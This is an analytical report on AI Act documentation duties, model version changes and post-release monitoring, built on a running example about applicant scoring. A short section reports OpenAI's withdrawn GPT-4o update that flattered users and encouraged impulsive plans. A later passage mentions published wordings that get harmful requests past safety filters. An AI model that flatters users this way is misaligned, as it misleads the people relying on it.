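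The Code of Practice combines the two lists in a single Model Documentation Form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, each item on the form is marked for integrators, the AI Office or national authorities. A developer that signs the chapter can fill in one document and give each reader the items marked for them. It may use another format if it records the same information.

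Integrators are entitled to everything marked for them, but the AI Office must submit a request stating the legal basis and purpose. It may ask only for items strictly necessary for its work or that of a national authority.

The signatory must have the documentation ready when it releases the model, and must publish contact details for requests. It must also check the quality of the information, protect it from unintended changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. The old versions could be very important to an applicant who challenges a rejection two years later, when the developer may have replaced the model several times.

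Integrators can also ask for information that is not on the form, if they need it to understand the model and to comply with the Act. The signatory must reply within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving the request except in exceptional circumstances. If the recruitment company asks on 1 March whether the developer has tested for career-break penalties, it should have an answer by 15 March. The developer may still refuse to provide the information, to protect its trade secrets. Until December 2027, it might also argue that the company has no high-risk obligations to comply with yet. That argument would be weak, because the company has to design and test its product before the rules apply.

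Article 53 sets no deadline for replies, so the 14-day limit depends on whether the developer has signed the Code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 large developers. Seven, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed part of it. The other five, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, had not signed.

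Signing the Code and completing the form does not prove that a developer has complied. The Code's own objectives, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* finds significant omissions and misstatements in the Code and warns that some could create a legal risk for companies that rely on it.

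### How the bank gets its information

The bank has no right to any of this documentation, because Article 53(1)(b) applies only to companies that build a model into an AI system. The bank depends on the recruitment company for information. As the provider of a high-risk system, that company must supply instructions for use and make the product's outputs clear enough for the bank to interpret. The bank must be able to give a rejected applicant a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

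Each company can pass on only what it has been told or has found out itself. If the developer does not mention the career-break penalty and the recruitment company does not test for it, the bank's explanation to the applicant will leave it out, even if everyone is honest.

### The questions a recruitment system has to answer

Punzi and colleagues worked out in detail what information a company would need to show that a recruitment system complies with the Act. They were researchers from three Italian universities and staff from the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, including its AI development and compliance teams. In their scenario, the bank is the integrator because it builds the system, which its personnel department then uses. The model comes from another company, and the bank does not fine-tune it.

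The recruitment system in this example works in five stages. It extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts the text into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, scores each applicant, produces a shortlist and leaves the final decision to a recruiter. A language model can combine several of these stages into one step, which makes it harder to find where an error arose.

The team first agreed on terms and on this scenario. It then divided Articles 9 to 15 of the Act (the main requirements for high-risk systems) and Annex IV (their technical documentation) into 94 separate requirements. In repeated exchanges, researchers and bank staff wrote 488 questions to help a company collect evidence for these requirements. Finally, the team examined which information might be missing when the model comes from an outside supplier.

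Each requirement led to between one and 22 questions. For example, a company has to justify the design of its test data by explaining which CV formats and languages it included, whether the data resemble real applications, how it chose the correct answers and who labelled the data. If each of the 488 questions took two hours, one person would need almost six months to answer them all.

Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Act leaves large information gaps for integrators and that the Code does little to close them. A company that uses an open model can at least examine the model's internal workings and test a fixed copy. With a closed model, it has to rely more on the developer's documents.

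The team reached these conclusions by comparing what the Act requires integrators to prove with what it requires developers to disclose. It did not send the questions to a developer to see how many would be answered, has not yet tested the toolkit with companies building real systems, and did not involve job applicants. Some of the paper's authors are bank employees, and banks that buy AI models would benefit from stricter duties on the companies that sell them. The study is therefore better evidence of what integrators need to know than of how often developers refuse to tell them.

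### What the company can find out for itself

The next table applies six of the toolkit's questions, slightly reworded, to the recruitment company in the running example.

| Question | What Annex XII supplies | What the company can test | What only the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What risks to applicants' rights could arise in normal use? | Intended tasks and the usage policy | Scores for paired applications with and without a career break | Results of its own bias tests and reports from other customers |
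| Which features of an applicant are assumed to predict good work? | Nothing specific | How the score changes when one part of the CV is removed | Which answers it rewarded in training |
| How does the system calculate the score? | Architecture and number of parameters | Whether scores agree with the judgement of experienced recruiters | How it trained the model, though perhaps not why an applicant got a given score |
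| Which patterns in the output would suggest a problem? | Nothing specific | Rejection rates for different groups in the product's logs | Whether the same pattern appears in other products |
| Which languages and groups do the data cover? | Type and origin of the training and testing data | Performance on its own German and French applications | How much German and French text the training data contained |
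| Could a fault in the model cause wrong scores? | Software versions and methods of distribution | Whether the same test applications still get the same scores | Known faults and planned changes to the model |

The company can detect the career-break penalty without the developer's help, using the paired applications described in the last section. It can also remove employment dates, change the instructions and measure whether the penalty shrinks. Punzi and colleagues suggest similar evidence, such as bias tests with varied applicant profiles and reports on what happens when parts of a CV are missing.

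Such tests show that a penalty exists but not what causes it, which might be the training data, the answers the developer rewarded, or an interaction with the company's own instructions. Without knowing the cause, the company can't tell whether its fix will work for other kinds of applicant or with a new version of the model. The company also has to think of testing for career breaks. If the documentation reported that the model tends to mark down interrupted careers, the company would know to test for this.

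The developer cannot answer every question either. It has the weights, but a model with 100 billion parameters does not come with a readable rule for scoring applicants, so a duty to share information cannot make the developer provide one. The developer might state in the documentation that it does not know how the system calculates scores, and warn downstream companies not to present the model's stated reasons to applicants as the true cause of a score.

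For this company, the most useful addition to Annex XII would be the developer's test results for the company's type of use, including the instructions and sample sizes used in the tests. These would help it much more than the number of parameters, which the annex already requires.

### Trade secrets and a "good understanding"

Article 53(1)(b) requires developers to inform integrators "without prejudice to" the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. It does not specify what happens when an integrator cannot get a good understanding of the model unless the developer discloses a trade secret.

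The better interpretation seems to be that the developer must give downstream companies a good understanding of the model but can choose how to do so without revealing its secrets, since the article requires the documentation to enable understanding and compliance. Another interpretation gives priority to secrecy and requires the developer to share only what it can disclose without commercial harm. This would leave little of the duty, because a developer could call almost any unflattering fact confidential. Recital 101, which Punzi and colleagues cite, supports a middle position by requiring transparency measures that are proportionate to what integrators need.

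The conflict is probably narrower in practice than it looks. The recruitment company mainly needs facts about how the model behaves, which a developer can usually disclose without revealing how it made the model. A competitor could learn a lot from the developer's training recipe or exact data mixture, but very little from the fact that the model scores candidates four points lower for a career break under certain instructions.

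Disclosure is harder when the company wants to know whether the training data contained real hiring decisions and the answer could reveal a licensing deal. The developer could answer yes or no without naming the source, disclose more under a confidentiality agreement, or let an independent auditor examine the data and report only the findings. Each option has drawbacks, and the company has to trust an answer it cannot check, but it would still learn more than if the developer refused to answer.

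Developers may also stay silent about a flaw because documenting it can help someone sue them. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could increase a developer's liability, while publishing good results on capabilities helps it sell its model. This motive is unrelated to trade secrets, but a developer can easily hide it behind a claim of confidentiality.

### Written agreements between the companies

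Providers of high-risk systems can also get information through Article 25(4), which requires them and their component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This rule is in the high-risk part of the Act, so it applies to recruitment systems from December 2027.

An agreement can be much more specific than Annex XII. The recruitment company might ask for:

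- the developer's results on tests that compare applicants, with error rates for separate groups
- access to a fixed version of the model for testing
- a named contact and a deadline for answering questions
- help if an authority inspects the product

The developer would probably want confidentiality in return, and a promise to report any serious fault that the company finds.

Getting the developer to sign is difficult. A developer with 18,000 business customers has a stronger bargaining position and a practical reason to resist individual requests. If each customer asked ten questions and each answer took an hour, the developer would spend 180,000 hours answering them, or about 100 people's work for a year. Most of the recruitment companies would ask the same questions. A standard package for each class of use would take far less work and would give small customers the same information as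 large ones.

Model terms could help with the imbalance, because a company that asks for officially recommended clauses does not have to argue for each one. The Act invites the AI Office to develop voluntary terms, but Punzi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that none had yet appeared. They mention two substitutes. One is a set of clauses for public bodies that buy AI, drafted in 2023 by a public procurement group with the Commission's support. The other comes from the Society for Computers and Law, a professional association. The procurement clauses would need changes, because a company building a system needs different information than a public body buying a finished one.

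Even good model terms would have limited effect as long as they were voluntary. The Act requires an agreement, but the developer can still offer one that commits it to little, and the recruitment company must then accept it or find another supplier.

### What developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023, is the most detailed measure of what developers make public. The 2025 edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens downstream, including usage policies, monitoring and advice for customers.

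Wan and colleagues invited 23 companies to take part. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 89.4% of them, and then discussed the rest. The companies could respond to their draft scores, and this step raised the average by almost ten points.

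The final average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The drop since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers made many indicators stricter and kept only nine unchanged. Still, some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest.

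The averages for individual topics are more useful to an integrator.

| Topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Advice and tools for reducing risk in products | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Basic information about the model | 38% |
| Safeguards in the model | 37% |
| Risks | 32% |
| How people use the model | 25% |
| Properties of the training data | 15% |

Developers are much more open about what customers may do with their models than about what could go wrong. All 13 developers published their permitted and prohibited uses, and 12 published evaluations of their model's capabilities. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence that their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so a customer cannot rule out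 that a model scored well because the test questions were in its training data.

The 75% for advice and tools may give too favourable an impression. Three of the five indicators behind it concern defences against attacks or extra protection for business customers, and another concerns detecting AI-generated content. The fifth gives a point for documentation on responsible use. A developer could earn all five points without mentioning job applicants.

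The index also has an important limitation as a measure of the duty to inform, because it counts public disclosures, while Article 53(1)(b) lets a developer send its documentation privately to integrators. Amazon, Google and OpenAI scored zero for basic information about their models, which includes size and architecture. Annex XII requires developers to give both to integrators, but not to publish them. The index also covers models that companies had chosen as their flagships in May 2025, before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. The scores show what developers disclosed without much legal pressure, so they can serve as a baseline for later editions.

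Commercial pressure seems to make some difference. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more because they take on some of the model's risk. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. Signatories of the Code scored 11 points higher on average than other companies, but the Code was too recent to have caused the difference. One of the index's leaders also helped write the Code.

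Public bodies have begun to check documentation in a similar way. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, includes a checklist based on the Code's documentation requirements. It argues that poor documentation in effect shifts the work of assessing risk from the developer to the institution that adopts the model. The recruitment company could use a similar checklist to compare suppliers, counting each blank field as risk assessment it may have to do itself.

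### Documents and product features

Integrators may also need things that no document can provide. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asked survey participants to imagine being on a product team choosing a model for a chatbot, and to rank several kinds of transparency by value. Some were documents, such as a clear statement of what the model should not do, information about training data, or a report comparing its accuracy, fairness and safety with those of other models. Others were model functions that the team could build into its product, such as expressing confidence in an answer or citing sources.

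A report on fairness would help the recruitment company choose and test a model. A reliable sign of uncertainty would help the bank's recruiter, who could open an application when its score was uncertain instead of relying on a cut-off. But the sign would have to be accurate for job applications, and the company could establish that only by testing it. If the model reported high confidence in unfair scores, the problem would get worse.

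### Documentation duties in South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, to take effect in January 2026. The act covers companies that develop AI and companies that use it to offer products or services. As passed, it requires suppliers of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring, to manage risks, provide for human oversight and keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe and reliable. These documents can help an inspector, but a recruitment company benefits from them only if its supplier has to share them.

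Colorado's law does require developers to share information. It applies to automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the developer of such a system must give each deployer:

- a statement of its intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses
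- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks, and the circumstances in which nobody should use it
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and having a person review its decisions
- the information the deployer reasonably needs to explain a decision to the person affected

The differences from the AI Act are easiest to see side by side.

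| | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | Companies that integrate a general-purpose model | Companies that deploy a system for important decisions |
| What triggers the duty | Supplying a general-purpose model | Marketing, selling or licensing a system for such decisions |
| Limitations | Enough information for a "good understanding" | Known limitations and risks |
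| Withheld information | No duty in Article 53 to disclose that something is missing | The developer must notify the deployer |
| Keeping records | Ten years after release, under the Code | At least three years |

Colorado's notice about withheld information is a simple improvement that the EU could copy. Colorado protects trade secrets too, but a deployer learns when the documentation is incomplete and can then ask questions or choose another product. Under the AI Act, the recruitment company may not know whether its developer found no career-break penalty, never looked for one, or found one and decided not to mention it.

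Like Microsoft's proposed wording for the AI Act, Colorado's reference to "known" limitations rewards a developer for testing less.

The Colorado law also has a gap, but it affects a different company. If the companies in the running example did business in Colorado, the recruitment company would count as a developer and would have to inform the bank. The law also treats a company as a developer if it makes a component intended for such systems, which could include the company that licensed its language model for ranking applicants. But the duty is to inform deployers, and the recruitment company sells the product rather than deploying it, so the law does not clearly entitle it to the model developer's information. In the EU, the bank is the company with no direct right to that information.

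The Colorado law exempts the developer of a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for important decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. Requiring both conditions makes the exemption harder to abuse than if it depended on the policy alone. A separate exception protects component makers that do not actually know a customer has built their component into a covered system, so they have little reason to ask.

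The documentation affects what the bank can tell a rejected applicant. Within 30 days of the rejection, the bank must describe the decision and the system's role in it, and explain how the applicant can request more information. That information includes the system's name, version and developer, and the kinds of personal data it used, but only as far as the developer has supplied these details. The applicant can also ask for a person to review the decision. The reviewer must know enough to understand the main factors behind the score, so a proper review would be difficult if the recruitment company could not identify them.

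The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), records that the governor signed the law on 14 May 2026 and that it replaced a 2024 act. The earlier act, which never took effect, aimed to prevent discrimination by algorithms and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), included duties to reduce risks as well as to disclose them. The new law keeps the duty to inform deployers but drops much of the rest, so a developer may have to tell the bank about a known bias without having to do anything about it under this law.

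The developers' duties are due to start on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay them, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. Some details were still open in late October, when the state's Department of Law held a hearing on interim draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the obligations under them. The department had offered only to focus enforcement at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind the state and did not define such violations. Companies need to know what the rules require before they can prepare for them, but most of the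 documentation duty is already in the statute, so a developer can start writing down its system's known limitations now.

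## Telling customers when model behaviour changes

The recruitment company's test results apply to the model as it was on the day of testing. Suppose the company found in March that the model deducted half a point for a career break, and then put its product on sale. In June the developer updates the model. The product still requests the same model name, but applicants may now lose three points for the same break. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a supplier's update can change how a regulated product behaves without any visible change to the product's code.

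### What can change behind a fixed name

Developers usually offer two kinds of model name. A general name points to whichever version the developer currently prefers, while a dated name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, is meant to keep returning the same version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined the documents of five developers and one hosting company, and found that four of the six offered fixed names. Anthropic made the firmest promise, but even that promise did not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

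The examples in the table come from Facchini and from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

| Change | Example | What the integrator can see |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | A general name moves to a newer version | A changelog entry, if the developer publishes one |
| Rerouting | Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash | A changelog entry, but nothing in the model's response |
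| Safety filter | Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new filter and the same weights | An announcement, or unexpected refusals |
| System instructions, the hidden text placed before a user's request | Three incidents in 2025 changed the instructions of Grok on X | Different answers |
| Compression | A host stores the weights less precisely to save money | Perhaps slightly worse answers |
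| Faults in the servers | Bugs in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak | Worse answers, whose cause went unnoticed for weeks |
| Retirement | The developer shuts a version down | A notice, then failed requests |

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines decides when the model changes. It loses this control if it rents the same model from a hosting company.

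### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that updates can change a model's behaviour. It compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 answered the same questions. On a test of whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

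All 500 numbers in the study were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. The critique concluded that the model's behaviour (what it does when given a particular prompt) had changed, but found no evidence that its capability (what it is able to do) had declined.

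Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. On the expanded test, accuracy fell from 84.0% for the earlier version to 51.1% for the June version, which called almost 99% of the numbers composite. The June version had also stopped showing its reasoning, although it was prompted to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

The March version's 84% is well above guessing and seems to contradict the critique, but the difference is probably due in large part to the choice of composite numbers. The critique excluded numbers with factors below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit, so a model can tell from the last digit alone that they aren't prime.

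The distinction between behaviour and capability matters less to an integrator, because either kind of change can break a product. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites another of the 2023 results: the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. According to the critique, the newer version had added text around the code, and the test did not check whether the code was correct. A programmer could delete the extra text, but software that ran the output automatically would fail. The ranking product could fail too if it expected a bare number and the model began explaining its scores.

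OpenAI openly presented the March and June versions as separate, so the study shows how much an update can change a model. It does not show that OpenAI secretly altered a fixed version.

### Changes without a new name

In Facchini's own experiment, language models received a pitch for a start-up and had to decide whether to invest and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. The experiment tested one fixed version, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, with identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, using 5,400 requests each time.

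In 2025, founders from elite universities received amounts 0.47 standard deviations higher than other founders. A year later the gap was 0.37, and an advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured had changed significantly (p = 0.005), and a repeat of the experiment five weeks later found no further detectable change. But no single effect passed the strictest test, which allows for the small number of names in the experiment. There is also no record of which model produced the 2025 responses, so the cause of the change remains unknown.

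The experiment also compared retired models with their successors. Every model favoured founders from elite universities. When DeepSeek replaced its older model, the gap between how often the model funded these founders and others grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts it gave to those it funded shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement. The recruitment company could make the same mistake if it checked average scores but not who reached the recruiter's top 20.

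Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes on a larger scale in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They used services that report the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each being one model as offered by one company), and they compared each day's probabilities with the previous day's. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

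This method costs about $0.14 a year for each endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints on a large marketplace reported the probabilities. The method in the 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's output. It searches for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model can change which one it produces. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different model twice the size.

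Some tests check specifically for substitution, in which a company sells access to one model and serves another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes compressed models among the possible substitutes. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a low-cost way to test resellers and reports a trial on 16 models.

An integrator could afford to run some of these detectors continuously. They show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it affects job applicants, and even new hardware can trigger them. When a detector is triggered, the company should rerun its own tests.

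### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI said its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway. The trial was poorly suited to finding the problem, since people often like being flattered. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. A developer that notifies customers only of changes it considers important will miss cases like this one.

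Withdrawing a model can also disrupt users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time to adapt. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but leave business access unchanged for the time being. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o every day, some of whom preferred its manner to that of newer models.

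### What developers have to tell their customers

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to keep the documentation for integrators up to date. Under the Code's transparency chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must update it to reflect relevant changes, including for "updated versions of the same model". The chapter sets no deadline and does not expressly require developers to alert existing customers. Developers must keep old documents for ten years, but they don't have to keep the old model running.

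The Code's wording also ties updates to changes in the information on its form. A new safety filter could double the penalty for career breaks without affecting the model's size, inputs or licence, so a developer might argue that it had nothing to update. The recruitment company could reply that Article 53 requires the documentation to give a good understanding of the model's limitations, and that an out-of-date description does not. The company could also use its right to ask questions, but it would first have to suspect a change.

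According to Facchini, the Act sets no notice period for changing the model behind a high-risk system, so notice depends on the companies' own policies. The table combines the terms Facchini recorded in October 2026 with a page from Microsoft, which resells other developers' models.

| Company | Notice or lifetime stated for standard models | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
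| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement of Claude Fable 5.1 before September 2027 |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1 removed from its standard service in May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Retirement date set 18 months after launch | None recorded |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised, in the only two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice. OpenAI gave no reason, although its policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance. It has kept to its minimum notice period in other cases. Its *Deprecations* page shows that on 11 June 2026 it gave six months' notice for older versions of GPT-5 and o3. According to the page, some customers may also be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using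 a model after its shutdown date.

None of the standard contracts that Facchini read guaranteed a stable model or a fixed notice period before the model is retired. Most of the promises appear only in documentation, which a developer can edit at any time. The recruitment company would therefore do better to put a notice period in its written agreement with the developer, if it has enough bargaining power.

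Three months may be too short for a high-risk product. Before switching to a new model, the company would have to repeat its fairness tests, adjust its instructions and update its documents, though it would not have to revisit all 488 of the compliance questions that Punzi and colleagues drew up.

### What a useful notice contains

A notice should give the recruitment company enough information to decide whether to retest, and enough time to do it. In this invented example, the developer announces a new version on 1 March.

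| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | New weights and a stricter safety filter; the architecture is the same |
| Names affected | The general name moves on 1 June; the dated name stays on the old version |
| Tests before and after | Average career-break penalty up from 1.5 to 2.4 points, using the same 1,000 pairs of applications and the attached instructions |
| Affected uses | Scoring or comparing people from written records |
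| Untested uses | Applications in languages other than English |
| Old version | Available until 1 December |
| Contact | A named team that answers questions about the change |

Developers need to take particular care with model names. After OpenAI announced that it would retire the dated version gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, a customer already using that version in its product had to ask on the company's forum whether the general name gpt-5-mini would disappear too (*Clarification needed*).

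Facchini also proposes that every response identify the model that produced it and carry a fingerprint, a code that changes when the system does. The recruitment company could store both with each score. If a rejected applicant later complained, the company could check which version had scored the application and look up the documentation for that date.

If a developer sent a notice for every server update, its customers would soon ignore the notices. It needs a threshold for sending them, which it could base on a fixed set of test requests. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of identical requests for which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as an answer from one and a refusal from the other. That measure would miss a new version that still returned a score but lowered it, so *RADE* also recommends testing whether the answers are correct. For applicant scoring,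 the developer could send a notice whenever the career-break penalty changed by more than half a point.

Some changes cannot wait three months. If attackers have found a way to extract dangerous instructions from a model, the developer should fix the flaw immediately, and advance notice could help the attackers. The developer can still tell customers the same day that a filter has changed and send test results later. Keeping the old version available for long is also undesirable if it is unsafe. Otherwise, the main objection to keeping it is the cost of computing capacity, which the developer could pass on to the customers that want the old version.

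### How the integrator can check a new version

Even a good notice covers only the developer's tests. Chishti and colleagues propose that integrators set their own minimum requirements, test each kind of risk separately, and refuse to adopt an update that falls short. They tried this by hand on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each three to five times. Results on tasks requiring a strict output format changed more between versions than results on the login and database tasks. One database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change, though with so few runs it could also have been chance.

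The recruitment company needs many more test items than that. Suppose the old version correctly judges whether an applicant meets a job's requirements 90% of the time, and the company wants to know if the new version has fallen to 88%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance, called the test's power, of detecting a real fall of this size. If it tests each version on a separate random sample, the number of items per version is approximately

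n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The next bracket measures how much the two accuracy figures vary by chance, and 0.02 is the fall in accuracy the company wants to detect. Because the 0.02 is squared, detecting a fall of one percentage point instead of two would take roughly four times as many items.

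The company can often manage with fewer by giving both versions the same items. Some applications are easy and some are hard, and with separate samples one version may happen to get more of the hard ones. Using the same items removes that source of chance. Items that both versions judge correctly, or both judge wrongly, then say nothing about which is better. The sample size depends on d, the share of items that exactly one version gets right:

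n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / 0.02²

| Old right, new wrong | Old wrong, new right | d | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | 8.8% | 19.6% | 3,840 |
| 6% | 4% | 10% | 1,960 |
| 4% | 2% | 6% | 1,180 |

Accuracy falls by two points in every row. In the first row, the versions' mistakes are unrelated, so using the same items saves nothing. Successive versions of a model will probably make mistakes on many of the same applications, so the lower rows are more realistic.

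Random variation limits the saving, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues found that the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. If d were 7% from this cause alone, the company would need about 1,400 items. The company should therefore run the old version twice before comparing it with the new one.

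The items must also be reasonably independent. A set of 3,800 items made by slightly rewording 100 CVs contains much less information than 3,800 separate CVs. To detect a two-point fall among applicants with career breaks, the company needs the full number of items from those applicants.

Everything except the model should stay the same during the comparison, including the wording of the instructions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) put logically equivalent questions to ten models and found that the form of the question influenced the answers in all 23 configurations tested. If the recruitment company rewrites its instructions on the day it switches models, it will not know whether the model or the wording changed the scores.

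A company can compare two versions of a model most easily while both are available. Once the developer has replaced the old version, the company can compare the new one only with responses it saved earlier, so it should store a full set of test responses when it first adopts a model.

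## Reassessing risk after release

A model can become more dangerous after its developer has tested it, even if its weights stay the same, because other people may connect it to new software, put it to new uses or learn how to get round its safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that AI agents undermine this assumption because they act and adapt on their own.

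### Why an assessment expires

New software around a model can greatly increase what it can do. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released some months earlier, on 2,294 real programming problems. The model solved 1.3% of them when it received some relevant files and had to write a fix in one go. It solved 12.5% when the researchers, without retraining it, gave it a simple interface for searching and editing files and running tests. A developer that had tested only the first setup would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of more than nine. The gain could be smaller for current models, which start from a much higher level.

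Cheaper computing has a similar effect because it lets people try more often. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 2% of the time would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Attempts are rarely independent, so the real chance would probably be lower. A success also matters only if the user can recognise it, which is easy when breaking into a computer but hard when designing a drug.

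Safeguards can also weaken. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests at release, and six months later someone publishes a way of wording requests that gets 40% of them through. The model then gives 40 times as many harmful answers, even if the number of people asking stays the same.

The simplest cause of increased risk after release is wider use. In the earlier example, applicant scoring had an expected harm of 60,000, based on 200,000 applications a month. If the recruitment company's product grew to handle a million applications a month, expected harm would rise to 300,000, even with the same model and error rate.

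Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), voluntary advice from a non-profit that predates the EU's rules, recommended renewed governance when an update significantly expands what a released model can do. A developer knows when it has updated its own model, but it has to find out about the other changes described here.

### Collecting signals

The 2025 Code of Practice contains the most detailed rules on monitoring, in its chapter for models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the text. From the time the developer places a model on the market until it withdraws it, the developer must gather information about the model's abilities, tendencies and effects. If the developer sells products containing the model, it must monitor the model in those products too.

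The chapter lists 11 example methods that developers must consider, though they don't have to adopt all of them. These include collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, recording breaches of the usage policy, and checking public forums and known malware for signs that their models have been used. Most of the methods fall into four groups, which provide different kinds of information.

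| Source | What it could reveal about applicant ranking | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | A sudden rise in requests to score CVs | What employers do with the scores |
| Reports from customers | A fairness test showing a three-point career-break penalty | Faults that no customer has tested for |
| Outside researchers | The same penalty in several developers' models | Effects of a customer's private instructions |
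| News and incident databases | A discrimination claim against an employer | Harm that nobody noticed |

The last row is a serious problem for everyday harms. Someone insulted by a chatbot knows it and may complain, but an applicant who falls from 15th place to 40th receives the same rejection letter as everyone else and has nothing specific to report. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore hear about many rude answers but very few unfair scores. To find the career-break penalty, it has to keep running its own tests after release, using instructions like those its customers use now.

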